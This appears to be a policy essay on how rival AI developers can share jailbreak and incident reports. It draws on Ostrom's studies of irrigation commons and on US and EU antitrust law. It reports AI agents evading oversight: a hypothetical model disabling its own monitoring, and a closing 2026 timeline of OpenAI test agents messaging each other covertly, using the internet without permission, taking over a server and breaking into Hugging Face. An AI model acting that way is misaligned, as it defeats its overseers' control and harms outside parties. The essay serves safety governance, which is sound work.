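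Every Thursday the syndics of seven canals hold a water court outside a door of Valencia's cathedral. No lawyers take part, and a crowd usually watches. The presiding officer questions the people involved, and the court decides at once under the rules of the canal concerned. That canal's own syndic takes no part in the verdict.

### Fines of a few pennies

The best early evidence on punishment comes from nearby Castellón, which ran a very similar system. Its books of fines survive from 1443, when officials imposed 441 fines, and 1486, when they imposed 499. Guards brought about two-thirds of the cases and farmers brought the rest. About 42% of the fines were for taking water illegally, and most of the others were for offenses like flooding a road.

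Ostrom estimates that some 1,000 irrigators each had about 25 chances a year to steal water, or 25,000 in total. The roughly 200 recorded thefts amount to 0.8% of those chances. Even if the guards missed three thefts out of four, farmers would have stolen on only about 3% of their chances.

The rules allowed heavy fines, but officials normally charged "a few pennies at the most". The books don't record what stolen water was worth. A farmer whose crops were drying out could presumably lose far more than a few pennies by waiting about two weeks for his next turn, so the size of the fines alone can't explain why nearly everyone obeyed.

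In Ostrom's view, most people will follow a rule if they believe it works and others are following it too. A farmer who watches his neighbours learns whether they are complying, which is useful even if he never catches anyone. A small fine stops the theft, shows everyone that the guards are paying attention and embarrasses the offender. If a normally honest farmer steals during one desperate week, a heavy fine could turn him against the whole system.

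Penalties for repeat offenders can still become severe. In Japanese villages that shared mountain land, they ranged from some cash and sake for the guard to banishment. A guard in Hirano once found thirty people, including the heads of leading households, cutting poles on closed land. They were there because they thought the headman had set the opening day too late to save their vegetables. The village asked them for a donation to the school.

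The earlier repeated-game model assumed a much harsher penalty, permanent expulsion for a first offence. Ostrom criticises different models, in which a single breach leads everyone else to break the agreement for good. She says none of the communities she studied or read about behaved that way. During the depression of the 1930s, almost everyone in another Japanese village broke the rules and knew that the others were too. They took only what they badly needed, witnesses kept quiet, and the commons survived.

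Ostrom may have made Valencia sound more democratic than it was. The historian Samuel Garrido pointed out in 2011 that her sources portrayed the irrigation communities as democratic. Peris-Albentosa (2015), in *El ejercicio de la autonomía local en las acequias de la Huerta*, describes canals run by an elected but oligarchic board. That weakens Valencia as evidence that ordinary members must have a say in the rules, though it doesn't affect the records of fines.

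### Kirindi Oya, where nobody enforced the rules

Kirindi Oya, an irrigation scheme in Sri Lanka that the British completed in 1920, serves about 2,500 acres. It gets at least five times as much rain as Valencia, but most of the rain falls within a few months. Most of the farmers were poor tenants, and many of the big landowners lived elsewhere.

Until 1958 the local official who supervised the fields received a share of the crop, which gave him a reason to get water to all the fields. The government then replaced him with a secretary who collected a fixed sum per acre, however badly the water was flowing. Some secretaries regularly took farmers to court for failing to pay this charge, but not for stealing water. By the mid-1970s the authorities had received about 200 reports of theft and acted on none. One illegal channel had been irrigating some 80 acres for about fifteen years.

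In those conditions, a farmer would have been foolish to wait his turn. Most farmers flooded their fields whenever they could, partly because deep water kills weeds and saves labour. Wealthier farmers relied on friends in politics to protect them.

Kirindi Oya differed from Valencia in too many ways for a comparison to show which difference mattered most. Its farmers were poorer, came from different backgrounds and had little history together. The scheme did have a clearly defined membership, but this did not stop the stealing. In Valencia the guards depended on the farmers for their jobs and earned part of the fines, whereas nobody at Kirindi Oya gained anything by catching a thief.

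### Eight principles and the evidence for them

Ostrom drew up eight "design principles" that the long-lived communities she studied shared and the failed ones mostly lacked. She called the list speculative and did not claim every item was necessary. In *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) tested the list against 91 later studies of forests, fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems. They also coded 77 cases as successes or failures where the evidence was clear enough.

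The table gives the principles in plain words and shows how many successful and failed communities met each one. Cox and colleagues split three of the principles in two. The totals vary because many case studies did not cover every principle.

| Principle | Successes that met it | Failures that met it |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. It is clear who may use the resource | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 |
| 1b. It is clear where the resource begins and ends | 22 of 26 | 9 of 16 |
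| 2a. The rules suit local conditions | 20 of 20 | 5 of 10 |
| 2b. Members get benefits in proportion to what they put in | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| 3. Most people who live under the rules can help change them | 20 of 26 | 7 of 23 |
| 4a. Somebody checks on the users and the resource | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 |
| 4b. Those who check are users or answer to the users | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 |
| 5. Penalties start small and grow | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 |
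| 6. Disputes get a quick and cheap hearing | 26 of 28 | 8 of 14 |
| 7. The government lets users make their own rules | 28 of 31 | 13 of 20 |
| 8. In large systems, small groups belong to larger ones | 27 of 31 | 13 of 20 |

Successful and failed communities differ most clearly in whom their monitors answer to. More than a third of the failed communities had monitors, but of the nine failed communities with relevant information, only one had monitors accountable to the users. Proportional benefits also separate successes from failures very well. Graduated sanctions separate them less well than their fame suggests, since 7 of 19 failures had them too. The evidence is weakest for the principle about nested groups, where the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

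These figures probably overstate the support for the principles somewhat. In 60 of the 91 studies, researchers were explicitly evaluating Ostrom's list, so they may have looked harder for its features in communities they already knew were thriving. Cox and colleagues also worked at Indiana University, where Ostrom taught, and she commented on their manuscript.

The direction of causation can also be unclear. A study of 95 community forests in India found that those with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villages hired guards once their forests were already in trouble.

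Critics make three main complaints about the list of principles. They say that it leaves out important factors such as trust, inequality and the influence of outside markets, that it comes from small communities and may not work for large ones, and that officials could treat it as a blueprint and ignore local circumstances. Cox and colleagues accept that the list is incomplete and say they can't settle whether it works for large communities, but they reject the idea that the principles must lead to a blueprint.

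The point about outside markets seems especially relevant to AI. Several studies found that people cooperate less when they depend less on the shared resource, and a leading developer may depend little on its rivals' reports.

### Talking, fining and both

People in real communities talk and punish at the same time, so case studies can't easily separate the effects of the two. In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) separated them in a laboratory, where groups of eight students played many rounds of a shared-resource game for money.

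In each round, every player divided 25 tokens between a private investment, which paid 5 cents a token, and a shared pool. If the group put X tokens into the pool, it returned 23X − 0.25X² cents, which the players split in proportion to their tokens. The group's gain over investing everything privately was therefore

G = 18X − 0.25X².

The gain peaks at 324 cents when X = 36, or 4.5 tokens per player. But a player who adds a token keeps what that token earns, while the pool's rate of return falls for all eight players. Purely selfish players therefore keep adding tokens until each has put in 8. X is then 64 and the gain is only 128 cents, about 40% of the maximum.

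The researchers varied whether players could discuss the game and whether they could pay a fee to fine another player. The table shows the average gain as a percentage of the maximum, before and after deducting the fees and fines.

| What players could do | Before the cost of fining | After the cost of fining |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | 21% | 21% |
| Talk once | 55% | 55% |
| Talk repeatedly | 73% | 73% |
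| Fine, but not talk | 37% | 9% |
| Talk once, then fine under a system the researchers imposed | 85% | 67% |
| Talk once, then fine under a system the players chose | 93% | 90% |

Fines without discussion left the players worse off than having no fines, because they punished each other so much that the cost exceeded what they gained. Groups that talked and then chose to have fines seldom needed them, so they kept nearly all of the benefit.

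That last result may partly reflect who chose fines, because groups already inclined to cooperate could have been more willing to adopt them. Only a handful of groups played each version, and students with a few dollars at stake are a poor substitute for companies with billions. The more useful finding is probably that fining without talking did harm. A board that imposed penalties AI developers had never discussed might set off a series of feuds among them.

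Later experiments found that some people punish those who contribute most. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter compared students in 16 cities. Players in groups of four could put tokens into a fund that benefited the whole group, then pay to reduce each other's earnings. In Boston, players mostly punished those who gave little, and average contributions reached about 18 tokens out of 20. In Athens, players often punished generous members as well, and contributions averaged less than 6.

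Some of this was probably revenge by people who had been fined earlier, and some may have been resentment of members who made the others look bad. This game resembles information sharing more than the shared-pool game does, because in both the danger is that people give too little. A developer that reports more incidents than anyone else could suffer something similar if its rivals quote the reports to customers or use them as grounds for a complaint.

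In Valencia's irrigation court, any farmer can accuse another, but people from other canals decide whether to punish. A group of AI developers that share information could adopt a similar, sensible safeguard by letting members complain about each other without letting any member cut off a rival on its own.

### Water runs out and warnings don't

Most of Valencia's rules limit how much water each farmer takes, which would make little sense for reports, since they don't run out. Hess and Ostrom (2007), in *Understanding Knowledge as a Commons*, note that useful knowledge generally does more good as more people share it. Their worries about university archives are that researchers will never deposit their papers and that nobody will read the archives. A year after the University of Kansas faculty senate endorsed open access to research, the university's archive held only about 650 items.

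The resource that an information-sharing club can use up is its members' willingness to share. A leaked report may help attackers and embarrass the sender, and after one or two leaks the other members will be more careful about what they write down. Unlike stolen irrigation water, which is replaced in the next rotation, a leaked secret cannot be recovered.

Hess and Ostrom leave open whether the eight principles, which came from small and fairly uniform communities, apply to knowledge at all. But some of Ostrom's communities did have to get their members to contribute. Nine irrigation groups in the northern Philippines share a dam of bamboo, banana leaves, sand and rock, which the river destroys at least once a year. In 1980 their working members were each expected to do an average of about 39 days of unpaid labour, much of it dangerous, and missed only about two. The three groups that supplied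 48% of the labour and materials received 55% of the water.

The groups divide the dam into sections, so each team can see the others' progress and easily notice a missing worker. A missing incident report is harder to notice. Ostrom points out that people can argue about what counts even when the work is visible. If the rule says that each household must send one person for a day, someone will send a child. Developers that send trivial jailbreaks do much the same thing.

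The communities also had advantages that AI developers lack. Their members had similar wealth and skill. They also expected their grandchildren to farm the same land, which gave them more reason to be patient than companies in a race have.

### Which principles carry over

The principle of clear membership applies easily to information sharing, although its main purpose there is to prevent leaks rather than overuse. The group also needs to define what information it covers, just as a village needs to know the boundaries of its forest.

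AI developers would find it harder to copy the rule that benefits are proportional to contributions. When a farmer who contributes little gets less water, his neighbours get more, but nobody gains directly when a developer that sends few reports receives none. Its models stay open to a known attack, which may harm its customers. The club could still give full access only to members that meet their obligations, as the Cyber Threat Alliance says it does, while sending urgent warnings to everyone.

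Monitoring carries over least well to AI developers, even though accountable monitors have some of the strongest support in the review. Irrigators can catch cheats with little extra effort while they wait for water, but developers would have to pay inspectors to look at each other's internal records, much as nuclear operators do.

Cox and colleagues distinguish monitoring a resource's users from monitoring its condition, which suggests a cheaper addition. A neutral body could regularly try known jailbreaks on every member's models. If an attack that one member reported in March still succeeded against another's model in June, the exchange would not be working. The test would also reveal a member that had fixed a flaw suspiciously early without telling anyone.

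Small first penalties make sense for late reports, sloppy labelling and missed meetings. A member is more likely to admit to a careless email if the result is a warning rather than expulsion. For leaks of dangerous information, the village of Shiwa in Japan is a better guide than Valencia. During a severe drought there, one broken dike could have done so much damage that even a single theft was too great a risk, and the villagers no longer trusted even their guards. All the adult men patrolled the dikes together every night until the drought ended. A club could take a similar precaution by letting only a few named people open its most sensitive reports and recording each time they do.

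Giving members a say in the rules should be easy with six companies, and the laboratory results suggest that it helps. But the companies may agree on rules that suit themselves. Valencia's farmers suffered if their own rules let the canal fail, whereas much of the harm from a badly handled AI incident would fall on people outside the group.

Quick hearings for disputes also seem worth copying, but the members would struggle to find neutral judges, because every AI developer competes with the accused company. A syndic from another canal, by contrast, gains little by ruling against a stranger. At least the chair should come from outside the group.

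For a club of six, nested groups matter less than they do for thousands of irrigators, but government recognition matters more. Fishers at Port Lameron in Nova Scotia had set their own rules for who could fish where and with what gear, but Canada's federal government treated the whole coast as open to anyone with a licence, so Ostrom rated their system as fragile. Competing companies are in a more awkward position than the fishers were, because a government may decide that their agreement is illegal rather than just ignore it.

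## What antitrust law lets competitors share

US antitrust law almost certainly allows AI developers to warn each other about jailbreaks, and probably allows them to share most incidents. It leaves less room for reports that reveal an unreleased model, and very little for an agreement on when to release one. In September 2026 the heads of several developers publicly backed slowing development together. The dispute that followed was about the pace of development, but it could easily make companies more cautious about sharing ordinary safety information too.

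### Lumber, boxes and salaries

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal per se, so firms can't defend them by pointing to good effects. Courts judge most others under the "rule of reason". The challenger must first show that the agreement harms competition. The firms can then point to a benefit for competition, and the challenger can reply that the firms could have achieved that benefit in a less harmful way. Customers and rivals can sue, as can the government, and customers and rivals who win receive three times their losses.

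An exchange of information may be evidence that firms secretly agreed on prices. The exchange can also be illegal even if the firms agreed only to share information. The Supreme Court developed most of this law in cases about building materials and cardboard boxes.

In *American Column and Lumber* (1921), 365 hardwood producers with about a third of US output belonged to the Open Competition Plan. Each sent its trade association a daily report of every sale, including the price and the buyer's name, and regular figures on production and stock. The association sent back summaries and urged members not to overproduce. It could audit any member's figures. A member that didn't report stopped receiving reports, and one that failed to report on twelve days in six months lost its membership.

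The hardwood producers lost their case, and their rules were much the same as the ones that would make an AI club work. The majority thought that real competitors would never tell each other so much. A harmless exchange doesn't become illegal because it has audits and can expel members. But these rules make a harmful exchange more effective, so they wouldn't protect an AI club that shared information in a way that harmed competition.

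Four years later, in *Maple Flooring*, the Court allowed an exchange among 22 flooring manufacturers that had about 70% of their market. They pooled average costs, freight rates and statistics on sales and stocks. Their sales figures covered completed transactions and didn't identify customers, and the association published its statistics where buyers could read them. The flooring firms had a much larger share of their market than the hardwood producers had of theirs, so market share didn't decide the two cases.

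*Container Corporation* (1969) concerned a much more casual exchange of prices among eighteen companies that made about 90% of the cardboard boxes shipped from plants in the Southeast. A company that wanted to know what a rival had last charged a particular customer asked, and the rival usually answered because it expected the same favour later. The Court ruled against the companies even though they had never agreed to stick to a price and new manufacturers kept entering the market. The boxes were nearly identical and customers chose on price, so a seller that learned a rival's price tended to match it when it might otherwise have charged less.

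In a cartel, as in an information-sharing club, each member can gain by cheating, and the others have to catch it. Suppose several sellers keep prices high and each earns $10 million a month. A seller that secretly cuts its price earns $20 million a month until the others notice, after which they all compete and each earns $4 million a month. The seller values each month's profit at 5% less than the previous month's. If the others notice after one month, the seller gains $10 million and loses about $114 million in later profits. If they notice after a year, it gains about $92 million and loses only about $65 million, so it cheats. Old figures are therefore much less useful to a cartel than current ones, because they reveal cheating later.

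In *Gypsum* (1978), the Court considered whether a respectable motive excuses competitors who exchange prices. The eight largest plasterboard makers, with about 94% of US sales, phoned each other to check what prices they had offered. They said they needed to do this to comply with a different law, which allowed a seller to give one customer a special discount if it was matching a competitor's offer. The Court didn't accept this as a general excuse, but it said that exchanging prices isn't illegal per se, and that the main considerations are the structure of the industry and the nature of the information. It also upheld a ruling that overturned the companies' criminal convictions, mainly because the trial judge had instructed the jury wrongly on intent.

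The most useful modern decision is *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), from a federal appeals court in New York. Roberta Todd, an Exxon employee, sued 14 oil companies that shared detailed information about what they paid managers and professionals. She didn't need to show that they had agreed on salaries. The court let the case proceed and said courts should consider whether the information is current, whether it identifies particular firms, whether the public can see it, and whether the firms meet to discuss it. The oil companies had used consultants to combine their figures, but some averages allegedly covered as few as three companies. Using a trusted third party therefore doesn't make an exchange lawful if the members can still work out each other's numbers.

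Antitrust law can also limit how competitors exclude others from an exchange. In *Associated Press* (1945), more than 1,200 newspapers shared news through a cooperative whose bylaws barred members from giving the news to outsiders and made it hard for a member's local competitor to join. The Supreme Court ruled against these bylaws, even though an excluded newspaper could buy news from other agencies.

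### A jailbreak, an incident and a delay

The market for the most capable AI models is concentrated, which makes almost any exchange of information among the leading developers harder to defend under antitrust law. Whether an exchange is lawful therefore depends heavily on what kind of information they share.

| | A jailbreak | An incident that reveals an unreleased model | A joint decision to delay a release |
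|---|---|---|---|
| What rivals learn | How to fix a weakness they may share | A weakness, and how far the sender has got | When the others will release |
| Age | Current | Current, with hints about the future | Future |
| Detail needed for safety | The attack itself | How the failure happened, but rarely test scores or a launch date | A safety test might be enough, without a shared date |
| Effect on outsiders | Their models stay open to the attack | They may repeat the failure | Customers wait, while rivals outside may catch up |
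| Probable position | Lawful | Lawful if the report omits commercial plans | High risk, possibly illegal per se |

A report of a new jailbreak helps both the sender and the rival that receives it make a better product. It is current and specific, which would count against a shared price list, but it doesn't reveal what the sender will charge or build next. The two companies have as much reason to compete as they had before.

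Developers could still violate antitrust law by deciding together how to respond. Suppose OpenAI tells Anthropic that a customer seems to be copying its models. Anthropic can check its own records and close the account. But if the two companies agree that neither will serve that customer, a court may treat the agreement as a boycott. It would help here as well to follow the rule Singapore's regulator set for banks, that shared information alone shouldn't decide what happens to a customer.

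The second example, a report that an unreleased model disabled its own monitoring while rewriting a large codebase, is harder. Rivals learn about a dangerous failure, but also about what the sender's model can do. AI developers compete on what their next model will do and when it will appear, so this report is closer to the hardwood producers' production figures than a report of a jailbreak is.

Safety researchers and antitrust lawyers worry about opposite reactions to this report. In Ding's model, described earlier, a rival reads a warning as a sign that it is behind and speeds up. That may be dangerous, but antitrust lawyers have little objection to companies competing harder. They worry more that a leading company will learn from its rivals' reports that nobody is close, and decide it can take its time or raise its price.

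Most of this risk seems avoidable. Engineers at other companies need to know how the model got around its monitoring and what would have stopped it, so the sender can leave out the model's size, benchmark results and launch date. The recipients can keep the report away from staff who set prices or plan releases. A use restriction like the Forum's would also help the companies show they had a safety purpose.

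An agreement to delay a release goes beyond sharing information, because the companies would be deciding together when customers can buy a product. That is close to an agreement to limit output. A court might hold it illegal per se, or at least require a very good justification.

The companies would say that the delay protects people, but the Supreme Court rejected this type of defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred engineers from competing on price for a project. The society argued that low bids would lead to careless work and unsafe buildings. The Court answered that firms can't justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful, because it is up to Congress, not the industry, to decide whether an industry should compete less.

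This leaves some room for safety standards. If developers agree on a test for whether a model can help build a biological weapon, and each decides for itself what to do with the result, they can argue that customers get safer products and a better way to compare them. That argument is weaker for an agreement not to release a model that fails. They would struggle to make it for a ban on releases before March, or for a limit on how much faster each model can be trained than the last. A company acting alone can delay its own model for as long as it likes, because Section 1 applies only to agreements.

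### What the agencies have said and withdrawn

The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce US antitrust law, said in a joint statement in April 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They reasoned that such information is usually technical and very different from prices or business plans. The statement drew on an October 2000 letter in which the Justice Department told an electricity research institute that it didn't intend to challenge a plan for exchanging information on cyber threats and weaknesses.

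The 2014 statement's reasoning, like the 2015 cybersecurity Act, fits information about a jailbreak that produces malicious software better than information about a model that deceives its own developer, although both are technical. The statement also doesn't address technical reports that reveal an unannounced product.

The Justice Department and the FTC used to offer more general guidance. Their healthcare statements set out a "safety zone" for surveys of prices and pay, and lawyers in other industries relied on it too. The agencies wouldn't normally challenge a survey if a third party ran it, the data were more than three months old, at least five providers contributed to each figure, no provider accounted for more than 25% of it, and recipients couldn't identify any provider's numbers. The Justice Department withdrew the statements in February 2023, calling them too permissive on information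 sharing, and the FTC withdrew them that July.

Those conditions would have been a poor fit for AI incidents anyway. Companies want to hear about a dangerous flaw within days, and if one developer had six of a group's ten incidents, its share would be 60%.

In December 2024 the agencies also withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The guidelines had offered some reassurance to joint research projects if at least three other independent research efforts could compete with them. The agencies advised companies to look at the statutes and court decisions instead. The FTC voted three to two for the withdrawal, and Andrew Ferguson, now its chairman, was one of the two who opposed it.

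Neither withdrawal covered the 2014 cybersecurity statement. The agencies don't appear to have replaced the guidelines by early December 2026, and in mid-November antitrust specialists were still asking them for guidance on AI. AI developers can therefore rely only on that short, favourable statement about a related subject and on court cases about the lumber and box industries.

### Stricter rules in the European Union

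The European Commission gives companies much more detail in its guidelines on cooperation between competitors, adopted in June 2023. Article 101 of the EU treaty prohibits agreements and looser forms of coordination that restrict competition. The Commission treats some exchanges of information as restrictions "by object", which means it doesn't have to prove that they had any effect. Sharing future prices is the obvious example, but the guidelines also cover sharing a company's future product characteristics that matter to consumers.

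An incident report that describes what an unreleased model can do could come close to sharing competitively sensitive information. A single message can be enough to break the rules. Competition authorities also presume that a company that receives such information and stays in the market takes it into account, unless the company clearly distances itself from the exchange. A developer that finds a launch date in a rival's email should therefore object in writing and tell its lawyers.

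The guidelines suggest precautions that would suit an AI club. Members can send sensitive material to a "clean team", a small group of staff with no role in commercial decisions, or to an independent trustee. The Commission also considers whether a group that shares important information puts excluded competitors at a serious disadvantage, a concern similar to the one in the *Associated Press* case.

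Technical cooperation between competitors can break antitrust law. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW about €875 million for colluding with Daimler on systems for cleaning diesel exhaust. Daimler avoided a fine by revealing the arrangement. At technical meetings, the three carmakers had discussed the size of the tanks for a cleaning fluid and reached an understanding not to compete to clean exhaust better than the law required. The Commission did not object to some of their other work, such as a standard filler neck for the tanks.

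AI companies that met to discuss incidents could do something similar. They might agree that no company needs to test a model for more than two weeks, or that none will advertise stronger safeguads than the others. Customers and the public would then lose the benefit of competition on safety, while the companies could describe the meeting as safety cooperation. Antitrust law can protect safety in such cases.

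### The argument over slowing down

The dispute of autumn 2026 began with an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that companies improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Anthropic would give outside evaluators continuing access to its work regardless of what other companies did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, and governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Amodei acknowledged that some of the coordination among companies was "legally challenging" and needed government support.

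The essay appeared on 12 September. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI all publicly responded favourably the same day, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Amodei wanted the government to mediate between the companies or issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said OpenAI didn't think it had to wait for an exemption before starting work.

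Three days later the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both new regulation and an antitrust exemption. He argued that regulation would create barriers to entry that protect the existing leaders, according to Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and noted that President Trump would set the policy. The Republican senators Ted Cruz and Josh Hawley rejected an exemption on the same day. Mark (2026), in *Smackdown for AI companies seeking 'antitrust exemption'*, reported that Hawley asked whether the companies wanted to "collude together".

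By early October the administration had hardened its position and was calling AI companies' request for an exemption "moat-digging," business slang for protecting a profitable company from competitors. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that the companies had asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together.

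Amodei called the waiver narrow, while Law360 described a broad exemption. The companies may have asked officials for more than Amodei had proposed in public. Both descriptions could also fit the same request, because a waiver limited to a few conversations could still be broad if it covered the speed of development, one of the most important things these companies compete on.

### The subscribers' suit

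On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California, seeking to represent paying subscribers nationwide. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes them as users in Florida and California who accuse the companies of publicly agreeing to slow down. The plaintiffs argue that a subscription is worth less if the main rivals have decided to improve their products more slowly than competition would have forced them to.

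The plaintiffs first have to show an agreement. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the facts in a complaint must plausibly suggest that competitors agreed to act alike rather than reaching similar decisions separately. The leaders of four rival developers backed one plan on the same day, which is better evidence than most plaintiffs have at this stage, and Altman's remark about not waiting for an exemption may also help the plaintiffs. But endorsing a proposal isn't promising to carry it out, and Amodei had said that parts of the plan needed the government's help, which suggests that the companies hadn't yet settled those parts.

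The plaintiffs also have to show harm. If the companies kept releasing models as fast as before, subscribers lost nothing. A company that slowed down could say it decided to do so alone.

The plaintiffs accept that companies may lobby for regulation or for an exemption, since US law generally protects such requests, but they object to a private agreement. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, also argues that AI could escape human control if for-profit companies set the safety rules among themselves.

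As of early December, the case appears to be pending, with no reported ruling on whether it can go ahead. It doesn't challenge the sharing of jailbreaks or incidents. But if it survives a motion to dismiss, the plaintiffs can ask for records of the companies' contacts with each other, which might include confidential safety exchanges. A company lawyer who expects this may tell engineers to write less down or to skip the next call, even though their reports are legal.

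### Guidance, an exemption or neither

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust specialists how the law should treat AI companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published their answers anonymously on 17 November. The answers are about slowdowns, but the arguments are also useful for incident sharing.

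Some specialists think existing law is enough. One said that US antitrust has long disfavoured exemptions and that the government should regulate frontier AI directly. Another accepted that fear of lawsuits might discourage some useful cooperation but suggested that a standard-setting organisation could work within current law. A little-known 1984 law also gives companies some protection already. Firms that notify the antitrust agencies of a joint research venture can limit their liability to actual rather than triple damages, and courts must judge the venture under the rule of reason. The law doesn't cover exchanges of price or sales information that the research doesn't need.

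The most common answer from the Chamber's panel was that the companies need guidance but no exemption. The Justice Department can issue a business review letter, which tells a company whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan, and the FTC can give an advisory opinion. One specialist said the replies would have to be prompt. Another preferred guidance to a statute because the agencies can revise it as the technology changes.

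That flexibility also lets agencies withdraw guidance, as they did in 2023 and 2024. Guidance also doesn't stop private plaintiffs from suing. The four subscribers could have sued even if the Justice Department had approved the companies' plan in writing, although a judge might have given the letter some weight.

The best argument for a narrow exemption is that only a statute can reliably block private suits. *Senators sought AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured such an exemption in the annual defence policy bill earlier in the year. They did so before Amodei's essay, so they weren't responding to the proposal for a slowdown. There is no sign that Congress had enacted the exemption by early December.

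The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 could serve as a model for AI, because its protection for competitors doesn't extend to price-fixing, boycotts or exchanges about future competitive plans. An AI version could cover vulnerabilities, incidents and dangerous capabilities, and exclude prices, launch dates and agreements on the pace of development. Reports of dangerous capabilities in unreleased models would be hard to handle, because they would warn of a risk but also reveal something about the developer's plans. A workable statute would have to let developers share that information when the warning can't be understood without it.

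Critics on the left and right think an exemption would shelter a cartel. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for one "a ruse" and propose another way to structure safety talks. One of the Chamber's specialists pointed to a long history of industries using safety as a pretext for standards that kept competitors out.

This objection is strong against an exemption for agreements to slow down. The leading companies would gain from a slower race, since they could spend less on each new model and would worry less about a start-up overtaking them. Outsiders couldn't easily tell a delay for safety from a delay for profit. The objection is much weaker against an exemption limited to sharing information about incidents, because a description of how an agent escaped from its test environment would do little to help companies raise prices.

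For incident sharing, a business review letter on a specific plan would probably remove most of the legal doubt, and the Forum could request one without waiting for Congress. A narrow statute would still be worth having if private lawsuits start to make companies withdraw from the exchange. Neither the letter nor the statute is a good way to authorise a slowdown. If the public wants AI companies to go more slowly, a law can set the limits directly, so the companies don't have to agree on them among themselves. Amodei (2026) moved in this direction in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlined legislation that would include limits on how fast AI systems can improve their own successors.

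The Defense Production Act also lets the president approve voluntary agreements among companies for national defence, which gives participants a defence against antitrust suits. The attorney general must first find that an agreement less harmful to competition wouldn't achieve the same purpose. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power to coordinate the supply of medical goods. An administration that describes the companies' request as an attempt to keep out competitors seems unlikely to approve an agreement to slow AI development, but it might be more willing to approve one for sharing warnings about attacks by foreign states.

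### When expulsion becomes a boycott

A group that shares only lawful information can still face an antitrust claim if it punishes a member. An expelled company can argue that its competitors have agreed not to deal with it, which antitrust lawyers call a group boycott. Courts have held some boycotts illegal per se, meaning without examining their actual effect on competition.

*Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985) gives clubs a fair amount of protection. About 100 office-supply shops in the Pacific Northwest owned a wholesale cooperative that bought goods in bulk and shared the profits among them. The cooperative expelled one member, Pacific Stationery, without notice, an explanation or a hearing. Pacific could still buy from the cooperative but lost its share of the profits. It sued, and the appeals court held the expulsion illegal per se because the cooperative hadn't followed a fair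 procedure.

The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. A cooperative needs reasonable rules and a way to enforce them, so an expulsion doesn't by itself suggest that the members want to harm competition. The Court said the per se rule might apply if the cooperative had market power or exclusive access to something firms need to compete. Otherwise the expelled member has to show actual harm to competition under the rule of reason, even if it was expelled without a hearing.

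A developer that lost access to shared jailbreaks would find it hard to meet the stricter test today, because it could hire its own testers, pay independent researchers and read what other companies publish. Its models would be somewhat less safe, but it could still sell them. The group could also reasonably argue that nobody would share secrets with a member that leaks them.

Expelling a member would be legally riskier if membership became more valuable, for example if insurers covered only members or government agencies bought only from them. Nuclear operators accepted a similar arrangement, in which their insurer effectively requires them to belong to the industry's inspection body. An expelled AI developer could then lose a large part of its market. A court would look much harder at the competitors who voted for the expulsion, so the sanctions that members fear most also carry the greatest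 legal risk.

A club can reduce the risk by using milder penalties first. If it sends a careless member only urgent warnings for three months, it does less damage to that company and can better explain to a judge why it didn't try something less drastic. It should also apply the same written rules to every member and record its reasons. Although *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* doesn't require a hearing, a company that has had one will find it harder to claim that the rules were a pretext.

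An independent panel could find the facts and choose the penalty when a member is accused of breaking the rules, as syndics from other canals do in Valencia. If five competitors instead vote to expel the sixth just before it launches a better model, their motives will look suspect even if the sixth did leak a report. Admission needs similar care because of the *Associated Press* case. A group that turns away a capable newcomer should be able to point to a published safety condition that its existing members also meet.

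## The AI incidents of 2026 and the plans for stronger bodies

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish AI models and datasets. OpenAI realised this a week later, after Hugging Face had announced the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible. By then, the sharing agreement among the Frontier Model Forum's members was sixteen months old, so the incident is a fair test of what voluntary sharing achieves. It also increased pressure for bodies with more authority over developers.

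### Who learned what, and when

Most of these dates come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who outside OpenAI learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team saw agents leaving each other messages and using the internet without permission | Apparently nobody |
| 27 June | An alarm led responders to a cybersecurity test, which the staff on call allowed to continue | Apparently nobody |
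| 5–6 July | OpenAI found that agents had taken control of an internal server | JFrog, which makes the server's software, learned of a flaw in it |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the attack itself |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the attack | The public |
| 17 July | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data | Hugging Face learned nothing about the cause |
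| 19–20 July | A further alarm led OpenAI to stolen Hugging Face credentials | Hugging Face, which confirmed the match |
| 21 July | OpenAI said its models were responsible | The public |

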